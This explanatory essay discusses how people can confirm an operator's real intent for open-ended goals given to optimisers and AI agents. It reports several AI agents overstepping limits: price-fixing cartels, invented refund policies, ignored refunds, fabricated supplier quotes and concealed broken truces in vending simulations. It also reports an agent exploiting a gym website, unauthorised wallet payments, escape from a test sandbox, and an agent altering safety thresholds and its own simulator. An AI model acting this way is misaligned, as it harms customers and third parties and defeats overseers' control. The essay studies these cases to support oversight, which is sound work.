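# Human oversight of automated systems: confirming that an operator really intends an open-ended goal

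## The problem of giving a machine a purpose that cannot be taken back

Human oversight of automated systems covers how people give a machine its goal, watch what it does, and stop or correct it when things go wrong. Oversight is hardest when the goal has no natural end, as with "maximise output", and the machine works faster than anyone can check. Norbert Wiener (1960) described this difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article for *Science*. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued that people who use such a machine have to get its purpose right before they switch it on.

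### Wiener's argument

Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but argued that the machine can finish its task before they work out how it is doing it, by which point their criticism changes nothing. He compared this to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. He was responding to the common reassurance that people can always step in and change a machine's course, because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in.

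Wiener drew his evidence from games. An IBM checkers program used the record of past games to adjust how it evaluated positions, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it was clearly better than the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought that such techniques make the designer and the operator lose track of many of the steps by which the machine reaches a result, while it is still running and they might need to intervene.

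A working off-switch is not enough, because the operator also needs timely information to know when to press it. Wiener explained this with a medical comparison. A paralysed patient cannot stand because he cannot move his legs. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have perfectly good muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand either, because he gets no report of where his limbs are.

If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, because it acts quickly and irrevocably and the data reach them too late, they need to check beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire", because a good likeness of that purpose is not enough.

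A slow machine leaves people room to correct a badly chosen purpose, and so does a fast one that reports in time or whose effects they can reverse. Wiener explained why that room matters in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated 1963. People usually get what they want by comparing intermediate results with what they expected and turning back when the two differ, so the feedback passes through them. When the feedback is inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, the designer has to foresee every step instead of looking a little way ahead and adjusting. Fail-safe devices help only with dangers that someone has foreseen. An engineer who anticipates that a pump might explode, for example, can design it to empty itself instead when it fails.

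### The bottle factory

Wiener gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener gave no figures, so these are hypothetical. Suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 80,000, and the owner loses EUR 0.10 on every unsold bottle. The surplus of 20,000 bottles costs the owner EUR 2,000 a day. After 180 days, the warehouse holds 3.6 million bottles and the owner has lost EUR 360,000.

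The loss is the daily surplus cost multiplied by the number of days before someone finds out and stops the line. A stop button that halts production within a second saves none of the EUR 360,000 if the first stock report arrives on day 180. A stock count on day 30 would have limited the loss to EUR 60,000. Nothing in the factory breaks down during this time, and each day is a success by the measure in its program.

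The program that runs the factory is an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on a stated goal. The stated goal is the words, formula or measure someone actually gave it. This goal is open-ended because more effort can always serve it further. Output is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the owner wants, and the two can diverge when the system pushes hard to increase output. While every bottle sells, output and earnings rise together and nobody has reason to distinguish them, but above 80,000 bottles a day they stop rising together.

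Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners, which got a high score by going round in circles and never finished the race. He adds that fully optimising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous, and researchers have since proved this for certain kinds of incomplete goal.

Swapping output for profit would make the factory stop at 80,000 bottles and prevent this particular loss, but profit is a stand-in too. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes an experiment by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the company Andon Labs. They had 20 commercial AI models each run a vending machine business for a year in a simulation, starting with $500 and a small stock, and told them to maximise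 profit. The researchers neither told the models to cut legal or ethical corners nor forbade it. Some models refused refunds by calling defects normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid processing returns. In a shared market, some fixed prices with their competitors, and three of them formed a cartel. Running the model cost money in the simulation, and in the logs models went from weighing refunds carefully to dismissing most of them.

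The working paper describes a simulation and has yet to pass peer review, so it does not show how often a real business would see such conduct. It does suggest that a better measure will not provide limits that nobody stated.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM checkers program, rejected Wiener's argument in *Science* in September 1960 (excerpted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). "A machine is not a genie", he wrote. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, either specified in advance or derived from those by the programmer's rules. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified.

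Samuel may well be right that machines have no will of their own, but the bottle factory example doesn't depend on one. The overfull warehouse fits what he calls a derived intention, because somebody specified maximum output in advance and the rest followed by rule. If nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, they need to take more care over what they put in. Samuel's historical verdict is harder to dismiss, since by 1981 computers had done a great deal of good and little of the harm Wiener predicted. But Samuel also remarked that the fully automatic factory still did not quite exist, so the conditions Wiener attached to his warning had hardly been met.

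Such cases arise more easily now that people hand whole tasks to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of actions on their own. ČT24's *AI měla muži rezervovat cvičení. Hackla fitko a vyházela jiné zájemce*, a Czech report based on Australian coverage, describes a man who asked his agent to book a popular morning gym class. The agent found weak points in the gym's website, booked further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed other people from the waiting list. When the man told it to undo this, it replied that it could not. He still got his class, which supports the point in *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for work between people and agents, that alignment can fail even when the agent completes the task. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that an OpenAI research model working on a trading app paid test fees from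 a crypto wallet without permission.

These are single incidents, and booking a class is not an open-ended goal, since it ends with the booking. But the gym case, like the factory, involves a limit that the person never stated and an effect that he could not take back.

### Owner, operator and overseer

In Wiener's version one owner seems to do everything, but most organisations divide the work. The owner is the person or body whose purpose the system should serve, which in the factory is the company. The operator gives the system its goal and may answer its questions. In the factory this could be the production manager, who types "maximise output". The overseer, here the shift supervisor, is responsible for watching the system and has the power to stop or correct it.

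One person can hold two or all three of these roles. When different people hold them, problems arise that have nothing to do with the machine. A manager whose bonus depends on output may be happy with a goal that hurts the company. The supervisor can halt the line but doesn't see the sales figures, which are kept in another office. This is another example of Wiener's ataxia, caused here by the way the company is organised.

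People can also oversee a system more or less directly. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches the system run and intervenes only when needed. A person over the loop sets the goals and reviews the results. Engineers use a finer scale, called levels of automation. In the factory, a person in the loop could sign every day's production order, and a person on the loop could watch a stock gauge. Someone over the loop might read only the half-yearly accounts, and on these figures the problem would have cost EUR 360,000 by then.

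### What "intent" can mean

Wiener advised giving a machine the purpose people really desire. Intent, broadly, is what the person giving the goal wants, including the limits they leave unsaid. But "what the person wants" has at least three readings, which Gabriel helps to separate.

The narrowest reading of a goal is its literal words, which Gabriel calls instructions. Wiener's favourite illustration of this reading was "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. The second reading is the immediate aim behind the words, which Gabriel calls the expressed intention. The last is the purpose the person would endorse on reflection, which is close to Gabriel's informed preferences, or what someone would want if they were rational and had the facts.

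The three interpretations of the factory manager's instruction to "maximise output" lead to different production plans. Taken literally, it means making 100,000 bottles a day. Suppose the manager gave it because the line had stood idle in the spring and customers had gone without. His immediate aim is then to fill every order, which takes 80,000 bottles a day and perhaps a modest reserve. On reflection, the company wants to stay solvent, so if one of its large customers had stopped paying, it would want to make fewer bottles than customers were ordering.

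Gabriel sees the attraction of having a system aim for what people would want if they were better informed, because intentions can be faulty even when clearly expressed. A manager who wrongly believes that the factory sells 100,000 bottles a day sincerely intends to make 100,000, and a system that carries out his intention perfectly will still fill the warehouse with unsold bottles. But somebody has to correct what people say to work out their informed wishes, and if the system does this, it takes over part of the owner's decision. Information also doesn't correct every bad aim, since a person can know all the facts and still want something harmful.

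Gabriel objects to having the system learn the intent from past behaviour, because many different goals fit the same behaviour and behaviour reveals little about situations that seldom arise. In years when the factory sold every bottle, for example, "make as many as possible" and "make as many as we can sell" led to identical production orders. The difference starts to cost money only when sales fall short. Somebody has to ask the operator which goal was meant, because the records don't show it.

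### Whether the system understood and whether the person meant it

A single "Confirm?" box tends to combine two questions, whether the system understood the goal and whether the person meant it.

Suppose the optimiser counts every bottle that leaves the mould as output, including cracked ones. The company may be fully committed to its goal, but the system has misread it. A more accurate paraphrase would reveal the error. Now suppose the system has the goal exactly right and restates it as 100,000 bottles a day, regardless of sales. The manager clicks yes because the phrase came from a head-office slide, and he has never thought about the stock. A more accurate paraphrase would not help here, because he has already agreed to an accurate statement of a goal that nobody intended.

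Philosophers of action distinguish a desire, which a person may weigh against other considerations and drop, from an intention, which settles what the person is going to do. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) looked for this distinction in the interactive AI systems described in 198 research papers. The overwhelming majority did not make it and acted on whatever the user communicated, whether tentative or firm.

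They also distinguish a wish that the user has formed but not expressed from one that the user has yet to form. In the first case, the system can propose a reading and let the user correct it. In the second, the user forms a preference by reacting to what the system offers, so different options would have produced a different preference. A manager who has never considered unsold stock is in this second position. He will answer a question about it, but his answer will depend a good deal on how the system words the question.

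The review covers tools for open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, and excludes monitoring and operational control, so it is not direct evidence about factories. Its main suggestion still carries over. Ram and colleagues propose that a system which is confident about what the user wants, but has little sign that the user is committed to it, should show a preview rather than act. For the factory, that could be a forecast of 20,000 unsold bottles a day, shown to the manager before the line starts. A forum post on advanced AI, *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, calls a related design target "do what I mean and check". The check is needed because a system can understand an instruction correctly without knowing whether the person really intended it, though even the check may not reveal that.

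Setting or approving such a goal follows a rough order. The first steps are to recognise that the goal is open-ended, limit it, have the system restate it, decide when the system should stop and ask, and test the goal on concrete cases. Once the operator approves the goal, the next steps are to consider how much weight that approval deserves and why people with doubts go along anyway, choose how closely to supervise the system, and audit whether the supervision was real.

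## How to recognise an open-ended goal and set limits to it

Before giving an optimiser a goal, an operator can check whether the goal is open-ended by asking four questions. Is there a point at which the work is done? Does the goal have a budget or a deadline? Does it limit the means the system may use? Does it limit side effects, meaning changes to things the goal doesn't mention?

Here are the answers for three instructions that a production manager might give.

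| Instruction | Finished state? | Budget or deadline? | Limit on means? | Limit on side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximise output" | No | No | No | No |
| "Fill this month's orders" | Yes, when the last order ships | A deadline, but no budget | No | No |
| "Keep the queue short" | No | No | No | No |

The goal "maximise output" has no point at which the work is finished, so a system pursuing it could leave the operator with 3.6 million unsold bottles. "Fill this month's orders" is far safer because the work comes to an end, but a system that follows it literally could still run the line through its maintenance stops, pack cracked bottles or pay any price for extra glass.

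"Keep the queue short" is an open-ended goal, though it sounds modest. Suppose the queue consists of lorries at a loading bay. The goal doesn't specify how short the queue should be or when the task ends. The system can shorten the queue by loading faster, but also by sending lorries away half empty or refusing bookings. Changing the goal to "no more than five lorries" gives the system a level to hold, but the goal is still open-ended because the system can always do a little more to make a sixth lorry less likely.

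An open-ended goal isn't always a mistake. A company that wants a cheaper glass recipe may want the search to continue, using methods its own engineers never considered. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that judging a system only by outcomes lets it do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. But wherever the answer is "no", the owner is relying on the system to stop or hold back for reasons nobody gave it.

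### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off when any of them rises, but can name only some of them in the goal. The attributes share limited resources, so at some point raising one means lowering another, and each has a minimum value. A robot changes the world bit by bit to raise the named attributes as far as possible, and the goal is its only connection to what the person wants.

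In a hypothetical case, a team in the factory has ten staff hours a day to divide between output (x) and machine upkeep (y). The company values the result at √x + √y, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the hour before. At the start, the team spends two hours on each task and leaves six hours unused. The stated goal covers only output.

| Hours on output | Hours on upkeep | Idle hours | Value |
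|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The optimiser first puts the idle hours into output, without taking hours from anything else, and value rises from 2.83 to 4.24. A manager who judged the system by these early results would have found it excellent. Once the idle hours run out, the optimiser can raise output further only by taking hours from upkeep. Output, the stated goal, keeps rising, but value falls to 3.16.

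Upkeep ends at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the goal left out will be at its minimum. That alone needn't be a disaster, since even at (10, 0) the company is better off than it was with six idle hours.

Their stronger result is that, under two conditions, optimising an incomplete goal eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The first is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when returns diminish or costs rise. The second is that at least one attribute omitted from the goal can fall far enough. In the staffing case, upkeep cannot fall below zero hours, so the damage stops at 3.16. If neglect could also wreck the machines or injure someone, the damage could go much further and leave the company far worse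 off than when it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the goal contained only two of these attributes, total value rose, levelled off and then fell, whichever two were chosen.

The model assumes that the robot pushes its goal to the limit, but real systems often run out of time, money or ability first. So although the theorem explains why good early results are weak evidence that a goal is safe, it doesn't predict what a given factory will lose.

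Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person replace the goal, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this does not help, because the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a named one, and the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. They assume an efficient robot, which takes from the omitted attributes only when the named ones benefit. In the staffing case, it would not reduce upkeep while there were still idle hours to use.

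With an efficient robot, the person can make steady gains by setting the goal to whatever matters most at the moment and updating it as that changes. At (8, 2), with eight hours on output and two on upkeep, an extra hour of upkeep adds about twice as much value as an extra hour of output. A manager who checked then would switch the goal to upkeep and let the robot shift hours back until each task had five, where value peaks at 4.47.

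The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it and doesn't stop them from changing the goal. Suppose the optimiser moves one hour a day from upkeep to output. A manager who checks daily catches it at 4.00, but one who checks every second day finds that upkeep has stopped.

### Agents that run vending machines

Andon Labs, which worked on the Harvard vending machine experiment, publishes a test of AI agents with an open-ended goal. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent can email suppliers, look up products and check its bank balance, while a second agent stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year and adds adversarial suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the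 end, averaged over five runs.

In recent runs, Andon Labs has told the model to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year. This goal has a deadline, but no balance counts as enough, and the wording effectively permits any means. The results are therefore harder to interpret, because a model that lies to a supplier is arguably following orders. People do talk like this at work, though, and few of them mean it as permission to commit fraud.

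Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, from a starting balance of $500. Claude Opus 5 has since raised the record to $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) places that figure in the competitive version of the test, which Andon Labs calls the Arena, but a more detailed Japanese report on TechFeed gives it as the average of five solo runs. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 made about $7,000.

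In the Arena, Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination. The agents could write to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

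Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring their emails would save money and computing costs without any clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won, so in this case an owner who had required refunds might have lost very little.

Models differ considerably under this kind of goal. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run. Yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it do so. Its misconduct also didn't put it ahead in the Arena, where it finished behind both competitors.

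Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less than earlier models on the solo test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* suggests that longer reasoning, rather than better behaviour, reduced its earnings. The model spent about five times as many tokens on reasoning as its predecessor, which filled its working memory and forced it to condense what it knew more often. It earned more when the testers lowered the reasoning setting.

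All of this evidence comes from simulations, some run only a handful of times. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, in a different kind of test. Fable 5 sometimes justified its conduct by noting that the customers weren't real, but Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a test from a real business. Until someone does, an owner shouldn't count on a model behaving better because the money is real.

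### Asking for too little and granting too much

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, had a milder experience in June 2026. After two days with Claude Fable 5, he called it "relentlessly proactive". He had asked it to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. When he came back, it had opened browsers, written its own screenshot tool, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to collect measurements. It also found the bug. In July, Willison (2026) suspected from an example in Anthropic's announcement that Opus 5 might work the same way, but he hadn't yet tried it.

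Finding a bug has a definite end point, which the agent reached, but the request didn't limit how the agent could get there. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan use Willison's case to argue for measuring how far an AI agent's conduct departs from what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. They named the measure after the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality.

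They describe two ways an agent can go wrong. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request, for example by buying a coffee plantation when its user wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie does what was asked but disregards the harm it causes along the way, for example by breaking into an airline's database to book a flight. A factory that maximises output regardless of sales is a Dionysus case, and the agent that emptied the gym's waiting list to get its user a place is closer to a golem.

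The coefficient has no numerical value yet. Schneier and Raghavan propose giving agents tasks with a tempting shortcut that satisfies the words of the request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks would have no honest solution. The agents would work in a sealed copy of a real system, and testers would vary how much freedom they had, because the tools and permissions around a model affect its behaviour as much as the model does. Scorers would judge agents by their worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. They would also check that the agent did the job, since an agent that refuses everything or asks its user too many questions could otherwise get a perfect score.

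Readers of the essay raised good objections. One doubted that testers could keep such an environment sealed. That month, OpenAI models taking a hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Another reader, Chris Heinz, rejected the suggestion that the AI, not the user, is at fault when it misreads an instruction. A builder who knowingly uses steel that fails one time in ten can't claim he never meant the bridge to fall. Schneier and Raghavan, in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, hope that AI companies will compete for good scores, and one reader pointed out the irony of curing overzealous pursuit of targets by setting another target.

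The most useful reply is EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a blog post by a programmer who thinks the fault lies in the authority people grant. He asks why Fable 5 could open browsers and write screenshot tools at all, and argues that people who specify only the result shouldn't be surprised by the methods. He would have asked the agent to find the cause first, leave the dependencies alone and propose the smallest reasonable fix. In his example, the agent offers to change either three lines on one page or a component that 11 pages share, and the human picks the three lines.

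His own benchmark would count how often an agent takes on more consequential authority without seeking approval. He admits that it is hard to separate harmless decisions from consequential ones. He also says that Schneier and Raghavan would rely only on precise instructions and good guesses. That is unfair to them, since they want to find out which restrictions on agents work and make those mandatory.

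Both sides are right about part of the problem. A better guess about what the owner wanted would have helped the bottle factory, while narrower permissions alone might not have, because the system was allowed to make bottles. For the scroll bar and the gym, narrower permissions would have been enough. Anyone setting a goal can narrow permissions today, but the coefficient has not been built yet.

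### A finished state

The simplest limit is a number. If an operator tells a factory to make 80,000 bottles, it should stop at 80,000. The drawback is that it also stops when a customer would have bought more.

A goal with an exact numerical target can still lead to unlimited work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example, in *Superintelligence* (2014), of a system told to make exactly a million paperclips. The system can never be completely sure that it has made exactly a million, because its sensors might be wrong. If a second count raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, its expected score rises slightly. When the goal gives no weight to anything else, even a slight improvement justifies any amount of effort, so the system may go on checking, and building better equipment to check with, for ever.

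One way to limit an open-ended goal is to let the system accept an option that meets a set standard, without looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing. For example, an owner could say that being 95 per cent sure of the count is enough, and the system would then stop after the first count.

Satisficing removes the reason to keep checking, but it sets only a minimum. A plan to make 100,000 bottles also meets a target of "at least 80,000", and so does a plan that ruins the machines. If the search reaches one of those plans first, the system can accept it. A satisficing goal therefore also needs an upper limit and a rule for choosing among acceptable plans, such as preferring the one that changes the least.

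In ordinary stock control, giving up the search for the best plan may not worsen results much. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a test in which five AI agents each managed 20 vending machines supplied from a shared warehouse. Four did worse than a rule-based method of controlling stock.

### Budgets and deadlines

A budget or deadline limits the damage even when the goal is wrong. In the bottle factory, an instruction that expired after 30 days would have saved the owner as much as a stock count on day 30. The drawback is that work also stops when continuing would be worthwhile.

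Budgets fail when a system can use resources they don't cover. A limit on the purchasing account doesn't protect the maintenance crew's time or other people's money, such as the crypto wallet from which the OpenAI agent paid its fees. Running costs can also lead a system to cut back on the wrong things, as when the vending machine models gave less attention to refunds.

Another weakness of a deadline is that the goal gives no weight to what happens afterwards. An agent that runs a shop for one year has little reason to protect the shop's reputation for the following year. In the factory, skipping maintenance in the last week raises output before the deadline and leaves the breakdowns for whoever runs the line next.

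Anthropic's *Project Vend* gives an everyday example of a budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was told to generate profits, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Willison notes that the model was also told it had room for about 30 of each product and should not order "excessively" more. Anyone can check whether the balance has fallen below zero, but the model has to judge how much stock is excessive.

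### Limits on means

An owner can list what the system must not do, or list the few things it may do and exclude everything else. The factory's owner might forbid the optimiser to skip maintenance, or allow it to change only line speed and the production schedule. The second approach is safer because nobody has to foresee every bad method. But it also rules out good methods that nobody foresaw, which can be the whole reason for using an optimiser.

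Written prohibitions have some effect. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour across the models tested. TechRepublic recommends that companies telling agents to maximise profit also forbid them to lie to suppliers, coordinate prices with competitors or refuse valid refunds. But Opus 5 identified a legal limit and later circumvented it, and Schneier and Raghavan mention a study in which AIs under pressure used forbidden tools.

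When a limit is serious, it is better to withhold the ability to break it than to rely on instructions. An optimiser without a login to the purchasing system can't buy glass, however it interprets its instructions. Technical barriers also fail sometimes, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment showed. And a system without purchasing access will need a person to approve the purchases it should make.

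### Limits on side effects

Limits on side effects deal most directly with the problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. They show that if the robot leaves every unnamed attribute unchanged, any gain in the stated goal is a real gain for the person. In the staffing case, holding upkeep at two hours stops the optimiser at (8, 2), with a value of 4.24.

That is short of the best value, 4.47, which requires upkeep to rise. The rule against side effects prevents this because it blocks good side effects as well as bad ones. Combining the rule with regular updates of the goal solves this in the model. At each review, the person names the attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, the robot trades one against the other, and the process converges on the best possible state. With only two attributes, as in the staffing case, the person names both.

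Outside the model, it is hard to specify everything the system should leave alone, because the list is long and nobody knows all of it. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software of an energy grid, with a goal based on the number of outages and on passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds so that fewer shutdowns occur, and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes give the agent its best score yet but put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

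The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are far too many such tricks to list in advance, and they try to measure how many. Their theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that a goal must contain before a highly capable agent can pursue it safely. This minimum is roughly the information needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must supply to be sure that at least one is achievable. If describing one outcome takes terabytes and the designer needs millions of outcomes, nobody can write such a goal.

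That result depends heavily on the assumption that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax it by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and they argue that the number stays enormous. People generalise far more freely. Someone who knows that a company doesn't want broken machines can guess that it doesn't want burnt ones either. The theorem is probably too pessimistic for a factory with familiar machines, but it is a good reason not to treat a list of forbidden side effects as complete.

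### Limiting how hard the system searches

Marklund and colleagues also find that the danger in their model comes from competence. An agent that acts at random on the energy grid is very unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. So another kind of limit restrains how hard the system pursues the goal, without changing the goal itself.

In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a precise version called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution, a collection of actions with their usual probabilities, such as the production plans that competent managers draw up. It ranks these actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random in proportion to its usual probability. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth of ordinary plans. With q = 1 it behaves like an ordinary manager, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches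 a maximiser.

This limits the average damage, even of kinds that nobody wrote into the goal. Keeping only the top tenth makes each remaining plan at most ten times as likely as before, so the average damage can rise at most tenfold. In general, for any measure of damage that is never negative, the expected damage is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If ordinary plans cause EUR 200 of unforeseen damage a day on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most EUR 2,000 a day on average.

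The worst case occurs when the highest-scoring plans cause all the damage. Suppose one plan in ten causes EUR 2,000 of damage and the other nine cause none, so the average damage is EUR 200. If the damaging plan also has the highest output, the quantilizer picks it every time. The result will usually be better, but EUR 2,000 a day is exactly what the surplus bottles cost the owner, so this kind of guarantee can still allow a serious loss.

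A quantilizer never finds anything better than a good ordinary plan, and it inherits any faults in the ordinary plans. If managers drew up those plans in years when every bottle sold, running the line at 100,000 bottles a day will be a normal plan, and the quantilizer will fill the warehouse much as the maximiser did. The guarantee also weakens when a harm depends on several choices in a row. Three separate choices with q = 0.1 can make a damaging combination up to 1,000 times as likely. Applying the method once to the whole plan avoids this.

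Marklund and colleagues study a softer version of the same idea. Their agent is rewarded for scoring higher on the stated goal and penalised for moving away from baseline behaviour that is safe but not very useful. They prove that if some baseline behaviours are better than others, some combination of goal and optimisation pressure does better than the baseline, however little the goal conveys about the designer's wishes. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof shows that a good setting exists, but not how to find it. AI developers already use similar methods when they keep a model close to an earlier version during training or stop the training early.

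### The factory's goal with limits

For the bottle factory, ordinary limits go a long way. The production manager could replace "maximise output" with this:

> For the next 30 days, make enough sound bottles to fill confirmed orders and keep up to 160,000 in stock. Stop the line whenever stock reaches 160,000; one reading of the stock counter is enough. Change only the line speed and the production schedule. Stay within the staff hours on the current rota and keep every planned maintenance stop. Do not buy, sell or sign anything, and do not alter the stock counter. If you cannot fill an order within these limits, tell the production manager and leave it unfilled. After 30 days, stop unless the production manager renews this goal.

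The reserve is limited to 160,000 bottles, which equals two days' sales. If the system kept making 100,000 bottles a day while customers bought 80,000, an empty warehouse would reach the limit in eight days and the line would stop. If none of that stock sold, the owner would lose EUR 16,000.

If the stock counter stuck at zero and sales stayed the same, the 30-day limit would cap the loss at EUR 60,000. If customers also stopped buying altogether, 30 days at full speed would produce 3 million unsold bottles and a loss of EUR 300,000. A weekly count by hand would reduce that loss to EUR 70,000, so the supervisor shouldn't rely on the counter that the optimiser uses.

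Under these limits, the factory can supply at most 300,000 more bottles than usual within a week, by drawing on a full reserve and making 20,000 extra bottles a day. A customer with a bigger rush order will have to wait or go elsewhere, whereas the factory could have filled that order from the overfull warehouse the same afternoon.

The manager also had to guess some of the figures. If the line stood idle for a week last spring, two days' stock is too little to prevent the same shortage, and the system would have to ask which risk the company would rather take.

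## Having the goal said back before work begins

The production manager now has a goal with limits, but doesn't yet know how the optimiser will interpret it. Pilots, doctors and soldiers have the same difficulty whenever they pass on an instruction, so they ask the receiver to say it back before acting. Their methods differ in how much the receiver has to add, which determines which mistakes each method can catch.

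### Repeating the words and explaining them

When air traffic control clears a pilot to a new altitude, heading or runway, the pilot repeats the instruction. Pilots call this a readback. The controller listens for mistakes and corrects them, which is known as hearback. The exchange takes a few seconds and catches misheard numbers, as well as instructions picked up by the wrong aircraft.

A readback works only if the controller listens to it. In February 1989, a controller cleared a Flying Tiger cargo jet approaching Kuala Lumpur to descend to 2,400 feet, saying "two four zero zero". The crew took the first word for "to", and the captain read back "four zero zero". Nobody corrected him. The aircraft flew into a hillside, and all four people on board died.

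A readback also can't reveal that the instruction itself was wrong. If the controller gives the wrong altitude, a pilot who repeats it accurately confirms the wrong altitude.

Doctors and nurses use a method called teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words what they are going to do, or to demonstrate it, for example with an inhaler. A patient can repeat "two tablets a day" correctly and still plan to take both at breakfast, when the doctor meant one in the morning and one at night. Asking "How will you take these tomorrow?" would reveal the misunderstanding. If the answer is wrong, the doctor explains in a different way and asks again.

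Teach-back gives a better idea of what the receiver will do, but it mostly covers the situation the speaker had in mind. An optimiser may run for weeks after conditions have changed. Armies have more experience with this problem, because their orders often go out of date soon after fighting starts.

### How soldiers brief an order back

Military orders include a statement of the commander's intent. The US Army's *Operational Terms* defines this as a short, clear account of what the operation is for and what the situation should be when it ends. The statement should allow subordinates to act without new orders "even when the operation does not unfold as planned". The Army adopted the idea in its doctrine in 1982, borrowing from a German tradition that gave officers on the spot wide freedom.

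Commanders use two kinds of briefing to check whether subordinates have understood an order. Subordinates give the first, a confirmation brief, immediately after receiving the order. They usually state the commander's intent as they understand it, their own task and its purpose, and how that task fits with what other units are doing. In the second, a backbrief, they explain how they intend to accomplish the mission, so they need at least the beginnings of a plan.

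The division between the two varies. In Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, the confirmation brief also covers how subordinates intend to do the job. The commander and staff use it to find gaps in the plan and places where a subordinate's plan conflicts with their own. A briefing can therefore sometimes reveal the commander's mistakes too, if the commander recognises them.

Talking through a plan finds fewer problems than acting it out. *Types of Rehearsals*, an older US Army lessons-learned text, recommends backbriefs as a good way to clarify the commander's intent, but only alongside a physical rehearsal. It criticises the 38 per cent of task forces at the Army's combat training centres that used backbriefs as their only rehearsal.

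### Whether officers did what their commander wanted

In a study of four US Army battalions published in 2000, Lawrence Shattuck tested how well commanders' intent survives when circumstances change. Holder (2017) draws on this study in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* to work out what a robot would need to act on a soldier's intent.

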